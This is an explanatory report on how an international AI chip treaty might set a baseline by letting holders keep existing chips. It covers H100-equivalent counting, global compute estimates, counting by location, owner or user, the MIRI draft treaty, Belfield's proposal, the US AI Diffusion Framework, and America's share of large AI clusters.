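# Who would benefit if an AI chip treaty let holders keep the chips they have

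## What a baseline for AI chips is and how computing power is counted

An international limit on AI chips would cap the computing power that countries or companies may hold for artificial intelligence. Every such limit needs a starting point, or baseline. The easiest one to agree on may be to let each holder keep what it has on a chosen date and apply the limit to what comes after. This would probably benefit the United States, where most large AI clusters (groups of chips connected to work on one task) are located, and the five American companies that own most AI chips. The size of their advantage, and perhaps who else would benefit, depends on what the treaty counts, which date it uses, and to whom it credits rented chips.

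An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model. Compute means the computing power available for AI, measured by the speed of the chips. The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper from Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the research group Epoch AI. That growth suggests why someone would want to limit compute.

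A holder's stock is all the chips it has at a given moment, not the number it buys in a year. The baseline is the amount of compute that an agreement credits to each holder when the limit begins, and the baseline date is the day of the count. Grandfathering means letting holders keep what they had on that date, or giving them rights in proportion to it.

Letting holders keep their chips can have quite different results from giving them rights in proportion to those chips. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, so a right to particular chips would run out within the decade unless the treaty allowed replacements. If it allowed one-for-one replacement, a holder could swap each Nvidia H100 for a newer B300 and have about two and a half times the compute. A right to a fixed amount of compute would avoid both problems, but the treaty would need a unit for measuring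 compute.

### The H100-equivalent

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Numbers stored in only eight binary digits are imprecise but quick to process, and Epoch AI's understanding is that the major developers now use them widely for both training and inference. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. The choice of number format seldom changes the ranking much, because a chip's peak speed usually falls proportionally as the numbers get longer.

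The conversion rates come from the makers' specifications, and anyone can recover them from the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which lists both units sold and H100e. Nvidia sold an estimated 215,467 B300s in the second quarter of 2025, for example, and they count as 544,384 H100e, or 2.53 each. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips of each of four kinds:

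| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip | H100e for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 25,300 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 23,300 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 6,700 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| Whole fleet | | | 56,800 |

The company's 40,000 chips have the computing power of 56,800 H100-equivalents (H100e). The B300-equivalent (B300e) measures computing power against the faster B300 chip, so the same fleet comes to about 22,500 B300e. Switching between the two units doesn't change anyone's share, because it divides every holding by the same number.

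Counting chips instead of computing power would change holders' shares a great deal. The H20, for example, is a heavily downgraded chip that Nvidia made for China to fit American export controls. A treaty that counted chips would treat a holder with 10,000 H20s the same as a holder with 10,000 B300s. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), the holder with B300s has about 17 times as much computing power.

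Rated speed leaves out other things that affect performance, though, most plainly memory. The H200, an updated H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory against the older chip's 80, yet Epoch AI counts both as one H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip profiles from a semiconductor research firm, also lists a faster connection to that memory, 4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35. The difference matters most for inference, where a chip often sits idle while it waits for data. The unit also leaves out networking, so a thousand chips with slow links between them count for as much as a thousand with fast ones, even though they make a poor cluster for training a large model. Nor does it account for the software that divides the work among the chips, which determines how much of the rated speed a user gets.

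These omissions could matter to a treaty. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li applied this index to the chips sold. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. By the end of that year, an average H100e could do roughly 1.8 times as much of this work as at the start. A ceiling written in H100e would not have stopped that improvement, and the holders best placed to benefit would be those who can still buy the newest chips as replacements.

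Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy but defends operations per second as the most useful measure. That seems right for a treaty, because rival governments can look up a chip's peak speed on its datasheet. An index of real performance would depend on which tasks its designer chose to test, and each government would have an interest in that choice.

### How much compute there is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 8, 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The second figure is higher partly because the Nvidia revenue data behind the first ran only to October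 2025.

Not all of those 20 million were running, because chips take weeks or months to get from delivery to a working data center. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. A worldwide baseline that counts running chips could therefore be 40 percent lower than one that counts delivered chips, and the gap could be larger for a holder whose largest orders had only just arrived.

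The growth rate has fallen but remains very high. Epoch AI originally estimated that the compute sold each quarter, as opposed to the total stock, had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, found slower growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two results are compatible because the longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, driven by the H100. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

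The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, or about 33 million, the total will be a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Recent deliveries make this rough projection believable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of what all chip makers together had sold by the end of 2025.

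Growth this fast makes the baseline date very important. If a stock triples in a year, two thirds of the chips counted at the end of the year were added during it. Holders that bought heavily that year would want a later baseline date than those that bought little.

All of these totals are estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, and most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for particular chips span a factor of about two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model comes close to those figures, with 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. A treaty that relied on the outside estimate would have credited Amazon with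 some 700,000 H100e that did not exist. Such estimates are good enough to judge roughly who is ahead, but a legal baseline would have to rest on declarations and some means of checking them.

### Whose chip is it?

Suppose an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data center and rents it to a Chinese developer, who uses it to train a model. If chips are counted by location, this one adds to Malaysia's baseline. If they are counted by owner, it is credited to the American company and adds to the United States' baseline. If they are counted by user, it is credited to the Chinese developer and adds to China's baseline.

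Epoch AI has a separate data set for each method. Its imports database, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, covers location, using customs records and domestic production figures. Customs records track goods across borders but contain little information about who will pay for the computing time. Epoch AI's ownership data count rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and do not cover the country where the chips are located. The ownership figure for China therefore leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it would not include the chip in Malaysia.

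Epoch AI released the third data set in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates the compute that five leading AI developers use, whoever owns it. A separate count is needed because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users, own very little of the hardware they run on.

Counting by location, by owner and by user all have problems. Location is the easiest to inspect, because data centers are large and use a lot of power, but counting this way credits the host country with machines it may not control. Ownership can be shared. Epoch AI assigns it informally, and some of the data centers it credits to a technology company are jointly owned with outside investors. A treaty would need a stricter rule. Use is the closest of the three to what most people worry about, which is who can build and run powerful models, but it is also the least stable.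 In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center of about 300,000 H100e from its rival xAI. That contract would move all of this computing power from xAI to Anthropic in a count by user, but would change nothing in a count by location or by owner.

The parties would also have to use the same method to count chips. Suppose an American company owns a chip in Malaysia. If Malaysia reports the chips in its territory and the United States reports the chips its companies own, both countries count it. If they swapped methods, neither would.

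### Shares, ratios and gaps

Once the parties have settled on a method and a date, they can calculate each holder's baseline share. If holder i has compute b_i on the baseline date and all holders together have B, holder i's share is b_i / B. If the treaty sets a world ceiling of C and divides it in proportion to baseline share, holder i may have C × b_i / B. When C equals B, each holder keeps the amount it had on the baseline date.

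If every holder cuts by the same fraction k, holder i goes from b_i to (1 − k) × b_i, and holder j from b_j to (1 − k) × b_j. The ratio between them stays at b_i / b_j because the factor (1 − k) cancels, and no holder's share changes. The absolute gap shrinks from b_i − b_j to (1 − k) × (b_i − b_j).

If two holders have 10 units and 1 unit, cutting both by half leaves them with 5 and 0.5, a total of 5.5. The last row shows the alternative of an equal ceiling of 2.75 units each, which allows the same total.

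| | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| Both cut by half | 5 | 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 4.5 |
| Equal ceiling, once both have reached it | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Under the proportional cut, the larger holder gives up 5 units and the smaller one gives up half a unit. The larger holder can rightly say that it gave up ten times as much, and the smaller one that it still has only a tenth as much, a gap the treaty now makes binding. Under the equal ceiling, the larger holder gives up 7.25 units while the smaller one may add 1.75, so a holder in the lead is unlikely to propose it.

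A cut that leaves the ratio unchanged can still affect the two holders differently. If training a leading model takes 0.8 units, the smaller holder loses the ability to train one after the cut, while the larger holder can still run six such projects at once. A proportional rule also applies to increases. If the parties later raise the ceiling to twice the original total, the holdings become 20 and 2 units, and the gap widens to 18.

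Whether a holder benefits from a freeze also depends on how fast each holder's compute would have grown without one. Suppose the smaller holder starts with 1 unit of compute and the larger with 10. If the smaller would have tripled its compute each year for two years while the larger doubled, they would have ended at 9 and 40, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. A freeze at 10 to 1 would then stop the smaller holder from narrowing the gap. If the growth rates were swapped, they would have ended at 4 and 90, or 22.5 to 1, and the same freeze would keep the smaller holder from falling further behind.

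## How treaty drafts and US export rules treat chips already owned

No international limit on AI chips is in force, so the best evidence of how one might treat chips people already own comes from proposals and US export rules. The most detailed proposal lets owners keep their chips but prohibits much of what makes a large cluster valuable.

### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

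Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft covers chips mainly because inspectors would have to find them before checking what the chips are used for.

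The draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100e, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit covers some clusters that a limit on speed alone would miss. For example, ten H200s count as only 10 H100e, but the treaty would apply to them because they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory.

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country must find all such clusters in its jurisdiction, list them in a register and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each country must update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction.

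This register is the closest thing in the draft to a baseline. Because each country reports the clusters in its own jurisdiction, the register would probably count chips by location, so an American-owned chip in Malaysia would appear on Malaysia's list. But the entries don't give anyone a right to compute. The draft doesn't assign any country or company a share of the world's chips or cap what each may hold.

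Ownership of the chips would not change. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are and remain privately owned if their owners can install the necessary security and monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into a manageable number of shared sites and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. Small owners would still depend on whoever runs the shared sites, and the obvious candidates are companies that already have large data centers. The US government could also force the move through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners.

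### Buying more chips under the draft

Owners could still trade chips, but each transfer would need two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Sales within and between member countries would carry a presumption of approval, so a member could raise its share by buying more. Sales to countries outside the treaty would carry a presumption of denial.

A separate clause lets the treaty's Executive Council limit the total by capping annual chip production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". The clause doesn't specify who gets the new chips, which could matter a great deal to small holders. Suppose again that one holder has 10 units of compute and another has 1, and that a fifth of each stock wears out every year. Producing 2.2 units a year would replace everything that wears out. But if the larger holder outbids the smaller one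 for all of it, after a year they will have 10.2 and 0.8 units, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. A right to replacements in proportion to a baseline would have kept the ratio at 10 to 1. A small holder might therefore prefer formal grandfathering, even though it preserves the gap, to an open market under a production cap.

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. So China would have as much formal power over the world's chips as the United States, however few chips it owned. On paper, either government could block a sale to a company from the other country.

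The same rules could also hold China back. Both governments must consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, so the US could block China from buying the machines it would need to make better chips. The draft also restricts research into faster chips and better ways of making them. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain, but under these rules Chinese chipmakers would find it hard to catch up. Although the draft sets no national shares, it would therefore tend to preserve countries' current positions in hardware.

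*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar chip rules but a different council. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten for countries elected by region, and it decides most matters by majority. The United States would keep the same chips under either text, but under this one other countries could outvote it on later changes, such as a lower limit on unmonitored clusters.

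### Keeping a chip and being free to use it

The draft burdens large holders mainly by limiting training. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations in total and further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

By the estimate of Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed. That is roughly 11,700 days of work for a single H100. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time for larger clusters:

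| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.8 hours |
| 300,000 H100e | 56 minutes |

Very large clusters would probably be less efficient than this, but the pattern would hold. The data center that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI, with about 300,000 H100e, could reach the limit in around an hour and would then have to stop the training run. A holder with a thirtieth of that compute could train an equally large model in just over a day. Chips beyond that amount would let a company do more training runs but not bigger ones.

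Even among those smaller runs, any above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. An American company with hundreds of thousands of chips in Texas would therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a modest model on them. The technical body may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some large clusters might be used for those.

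A large stock of chips would still be an advantage for inference. The draft lets owners keep running existing models, including those behind ChatGPT, and a company with twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users. Suppose two companies each keep 100 units of compute. One had used 70 for training and 30 for inference, while the other had used 20 for training and 80 for inference. The first company would have to find new work for far more of its chips. If many owners switched to inference at once, the price of computing time would probably fall.

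Inspectors might also restrict how the chips run. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slowing those connections is one way to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. An owner who had paid for a fast network across a whole data center would lose most of its benefit, while an owner with as many H100e and a cheap network would lose little. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the draft would require its owner to switch it off.

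The permission to run existing models rests on a judgment from August 2025, several generations of models ago, that inference on them did not obviously pose much danger. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would also have to control inference if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running. A right to keep chips may therefore be worth less the later governments sign.

The treaty's drafters list as one cost of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The draft does not take away models that American companies have already trained, so the lead would not disappear immediately. But those companies could no longer use their larger clusters to train bigger models than anyone else, and the limits on research would close off most other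 ways of staying ahead. The United States would give up the most strategically important use of its chips in return for assurance that China was not training such models either.

A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand its covered clusters to an approved holder abroad or disable them. The country with the most compute would have the most to lose by withdrawing, assuming anyone could make it comply.

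### Why concentration makes chips easier to monitor

A treaty could move chips from large holders to small ones, but that might make inspections harder. Scher and Thiergart argue that if fewer countries have enough compute to train a leading model, fewer governments have to join an agreement and accept inspections. They give export controls as one way to keep the number of such countries small. Having fewer sites within a country also means there are fewer buildings to secure and watch.

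For this purpose, it matters where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. People elsewhere can still rent computing time over the internet. Treaty drafters therefore have a practical reason to leave most chips in the United States and count them by location, even if they don't want to favor American companies.

The concentration of chips is less reassuring to a country that has few of them. If the United States left the treaty or broke it openly, it could start training with far more compute than anyone else. Scher and colleagues call the general problem breakout, meaning that the more chips exist, the less time other countries have to stop a violator. They think destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a violator by a decade or more, but they prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing AI. They also mention giving the United States and China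 switches to permanently disable each other's clusters, and moving important data centers to third countries that could seize them. China would probably gain more from either arrangement, because the United States would be putting more compute at risk.

Chips concentrated in a few countries may still be spread over many sites. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small facilities.

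Existing chips are harder to track than new ones, which come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could start following them. Millions of older chips are in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center of 10,000 H100e, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A baseline would therefore be most accurate for holders with the biggest sites. American cloud companies could hide very little, while a government with many small clusters might keep some off the register. Under a strict limit on declared chips, those hidden clusters would narrow the American advantage somewhat.

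### Controlling new chips instead of old ones

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes leaving existing chips alone and controlling the supply of new ones. Under the plan, countries would regulate large training runs at home, and an International AI Agency, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would check their rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that the new agency found compliant import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would set up a joint project with companies to train the largest models.

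The Secure Chips Agreement would not require anyone to hand over chips. Belfield argues that this is safe because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that old ones fall behind within years or even months, and a country without access to new chips soon cannot compete. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so a country that stopped buying at the start of that year would have lost two thirds of its share of the total by the end, even if it kept all its chips.

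The argument holds only while everyone else keeps buying better chips. MIRI's draft would allow a cap on production and would restrict the design of faster chips, so an old chip would stay competitive for as long as it runs. The right to keep existing chips is therefore worth much more under a general freeze than under a rule that only withholds new chips from some countries. A freeze would give large holders more reason to insist on grandfathering and small holders more reason to resist it.

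The Secure Chips Agreement would let compliant countries accumulate large amounts of compute, so the largest holders could keep growing. It would give most leverage to the countries that control the supply chain, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry would cover both existing chips and new deliveries, and could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Four of the six are among the five American companies with the most AI chips, so much of the data would come from the companies with the most to protect.

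Belfield expects some countries to find this unfair. Critics have long complained that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for the agreement, lets some countries have a dangerous capability and forbids it to others. Large importers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might object for the same reason. China could see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield replies that it would at least offer a way to regain access to chips that American export controls had cut off. That offer is less valuable now than in 2024, because in January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, began reviewing sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case.

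The joint project would affect American companies differently than the Secure Chips Agreement would. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Once the project had moved on to the next generation, it could sell its older chips to others. Google or Microsoft would keep their existing data centers, but they would no longer have first choice of replacement chips. The interests of the United States and of the companies that own most of its chips would then no longer match.

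### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States came close to rationing compute by country in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule usually known as the AI Diffusion Framework. Its stated purpose was to let advanced chips spread to destinations that did not raise security concerns while keeping them from others. Unlike a treaty, it was one government's decision about other countries' purchases, and it set no limit on how many chips the United States itself could hold.

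The rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), but made exceptions that depended on the destination. The most favored group had 18 members, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could get the most advanced chips without a license if they met certification requirements. Macau and the countries in US export group D:5, including China, got neither the exceptions nor an allocation.

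Most of the world was in between. For these countries, the rule set allocations covering 2025 to 2027, according to *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, a summary on the website PolicyRisk. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group. Poland, Portugal and Austria were outside it, as were India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states.

An exception for low volumes let a single buyer outside group D:5 receive chips with a Total Processing Performance of up to 26.9 million a year. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824, and the yearly limit came to about 1,700 H100s. That would be plenty for a university or a modest company, but a buyer would need more than 170 years at that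 rate to acquire enough chips for a data center of 300,000 H100e. An American regulator had thus already written a limit on computing power in a unit much like the H100e, and it would have allowed fewer of a faster chip such as the B300.

The rule also let companies with large data centers apply for approval as "validated end users", which allowed them to receive more chips if they met security conditions. This status had a national version and a universal one, which Kelley Drye describes as open to companies from the United States and some allied countries. American cloud companies could use the universal version to build in many countries under one approval. A middle-group country that wanted more compute than its own companies could import would probably have had to get it from a foreign cloud company, most likely an American one.

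In return for the universal status, the American companies had to keep a minimum share of their computing power in the United States. This would have helped the United States in any count by location, since part of the companies' future growth would have had to happen there. It would have made little difference in a count by owner, because the same companies would have owned the chips wherever they put them. The rule therefore most clearly favored the United States as a place for data centers. It also favored American cloud companies over local rivals abroad, though it limited the share of their computing power they could put there.

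The US export rules let owners abroad keep the chips they already had. The license requirement applied to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so an owner could go on using a chip but might need a license to sell it, even domestically. The country allocations covered purchases from 2025 onward, so a country that had bought heavily in 2024 kept those chips on top of its allowance, while one that had waited got no extra allowance. MIRI's draft treats use and resale in nearly the opposite way, with easy sales between members and strict limits on use.

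The allocations were never tested in practice. The rule took effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, and a year for a few provisions. That May, under the Trump administration, the bureau announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The bureau also promised a formal notice and a replacement. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct. A government that had planned its data centers around its allocation would have had no say when the US dropped the figures after four months.

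## The United States, where most large AI clusters stand

Under a baseline that counts chips by location, the United States would probably have about three quarters of the world's total. But that estimate dates from spring 2025 and is based on a sample of 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI has since retired the data set behind it.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

In May 2025, Epoch AI reported that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had given the same shares a month earlier from the same data set, so the two publications give only one independent estimate.

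To build the data set, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps. The searches found more than 20,000 websites. The language model GPT-4o picked out about 2,500 possible clusters, which people then checked. The team added systems from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts looked for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

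A cluster qualified if, when it started up, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster. By March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100e. The national shares use only 470 of the 825 entries collected. They exclude 113 clusters that were only planned, 92 possible duplicates, and others that were too small, too uncertain or perhaps spread over several sites.

With a sample this small, one large cluster can change the result. Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, made up more than a fifth of the American performance in the data. Without it, the US share would have been about 70 percent instead of 75.

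The Chinese share is also hard for outsiders to check. The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. In the public data, Epoch AI removes the names and links of Chinese clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure, which can change a value by as much as a third.

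Some gaps in the data set probably make the US share too low, and others make it too high. The data set includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had produced but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, since Google uses those itself and has little reason to publicize them. Most of the missing TPUs are probably in the United States. But the data set also has none of the roughly one million H20s made for China. According to public reports, ByteDance and Tencent, two Chinese internet companies, had 540,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, but the researchers could identify only about 8,000.

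A comparison with national totals suggests that the Chinese share is too high, not too low. The market research firm IDC estimated China's total 16-bit computing speed at the end of 2024, and the data set had 20 percent of it. For the world as a whole, a comparison with chip production gives coverage of only 9 to 12.5 percent. The table shows how much uneven coverage could matter:

| Share of real capacity in the data set | United States | China | Others |
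|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% in China, 10% elsewhere | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| 10% in China, 20% elsewhere | 65% | 26% | 9% |

The IDC figures make the second row more likely than the third, but IDC may have missed chips that Chinese owners keep quiet about.

The choice of unit matters here too, because the 75 and 15 percent shares are based on 16-bit speed. By that measure, the American clusters had just under five times as much compute as the Chinese ones, but in H100e they had almost eight times as much, 850,000 against 110,000. Many of the Chinese clusters apparently used chips that can't process 8-bit numbers. Such a chip counts for half as much in H100e as it does at 16 bits, because the H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. In H100e, China's share would have been nearer 10 percent than 15. Writing a treaty in H100e could therefore cut China's share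 by about a third, apart from any effect of the baseline date.

### What Epoch AI tracks now

Epoch AI now directs readers to a newer database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that staff find each site through news reports or permits, then study satellite images of it. They estimate how much heat the equipment produces, and so how much power it uses, from the number and size of the cooling fans. The owner's recent purchases suggest which chips are inside. Staff then divide the site's power by the power one such chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, to estimate the number of chips.

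At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Such estimates would be too imprecise to set a legal baseline but good enough to expose a grossly false declaration, and they don't require the owner's cooperation. The method works less well for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

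The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites holding about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By mid-September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of world compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by the end of November it covered 99 sites. It grew both because of new construction and because Epoch AI found sites that already existed.

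Some of the 99 sites are unfinished, because Epoch AI lists a planned data center once construction has started. But its coverage estimate refers to compute already deployed. On December 3, 2026, that estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

The five largest sites by compute in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States:

| Site | State | Owner | H100e |
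|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100e, nearly six times as much as all the American clusters in the 2025 data set.

Epoch AI's data don't yield a new figure for the US share, because they began with American sites and still cover the country more thoroughly than others, although they include smaller sites abroad. They also leave out most data centers that opened before 2024 and probably miss many smaller ones. Three quarters is still a reasonable working figure, but a treaty would need a more accurate one. If the world's stock is about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, each percentage point equals 500,000 H100e.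 The difference between a US share of 65 percent and one of 81 percent would be 8 million H100e, more than the five largest sites have combined.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), published in June by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also puts the US share at around 75 percent. The number comes from Epoch AI, so the study doesn't independently confirm the estimate, and it doesn't forecast how the share will change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, projects that the United States will host roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade, China 15 percent and Europe 3 to 5 percent.

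### What a government gains from chips on its soil

The US government does not own most of these chips, so a large American baseline would not give it their computing time or the income from selling that time. But it would have authority over the buildings and the people who run them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a company is easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with once it has invested in a country than when it serves that country from abroad. A host government can tax the operator, require it to store certain data locally and make it work with local partners. It can also send inspectors or have the power cut off, whereas a foreign government could only request such measures.

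Control over chips matters most in an emergency. If several governments needed computing time during the same crisis, providers might have to ration it, and a country that relied on data centers abroad could have its access cut. A country with enough chips at home can also guard its military models and the data they process itself.

A host country could also gain bargaining power from its ability to withhold computing time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a host to an oil exporter, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could be enough to do real harm to others if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. The United States hosts a far larger share. It also has the most to offer in a treaty, since any proportional cut would remove more compute from its territory than from any other country's.

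The owner's gain is mostly money. In the Carnegie study's financial model, a data center with 100 megawatts of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity and is worth about $10 billion over its life. The host collects part of this in taxes, but American states compete for data centers by giving some of it back. Typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to the owner of such a site.

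Most of the owners are American, but the country's gain and the owners' gain would differ once a chip wore out. If the treaty credited the chip to the country, the US government could decide who got to replace it, and might choose a different company or a government laboratory. If the treaty credited the chip to its owner, the company could perhaps put the replacement in Norway or Malaysia. The company would still have the same amount of compute, but the United States would lose the tax revenue and the power to inspect the site or shut it down.

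Hosting the chips would also have drawbacks under a treaty. The country with the most declared clusters would have the most foreign inspectors, who might learn things about American companies' work that competitors would like to know. Hosting also doesn't guarantee control over what the chips produce, since a foreign-owned data center may run models that the host can't update or inspect without the company's help. This is a smaller problem for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

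### American export law and chips in other countries

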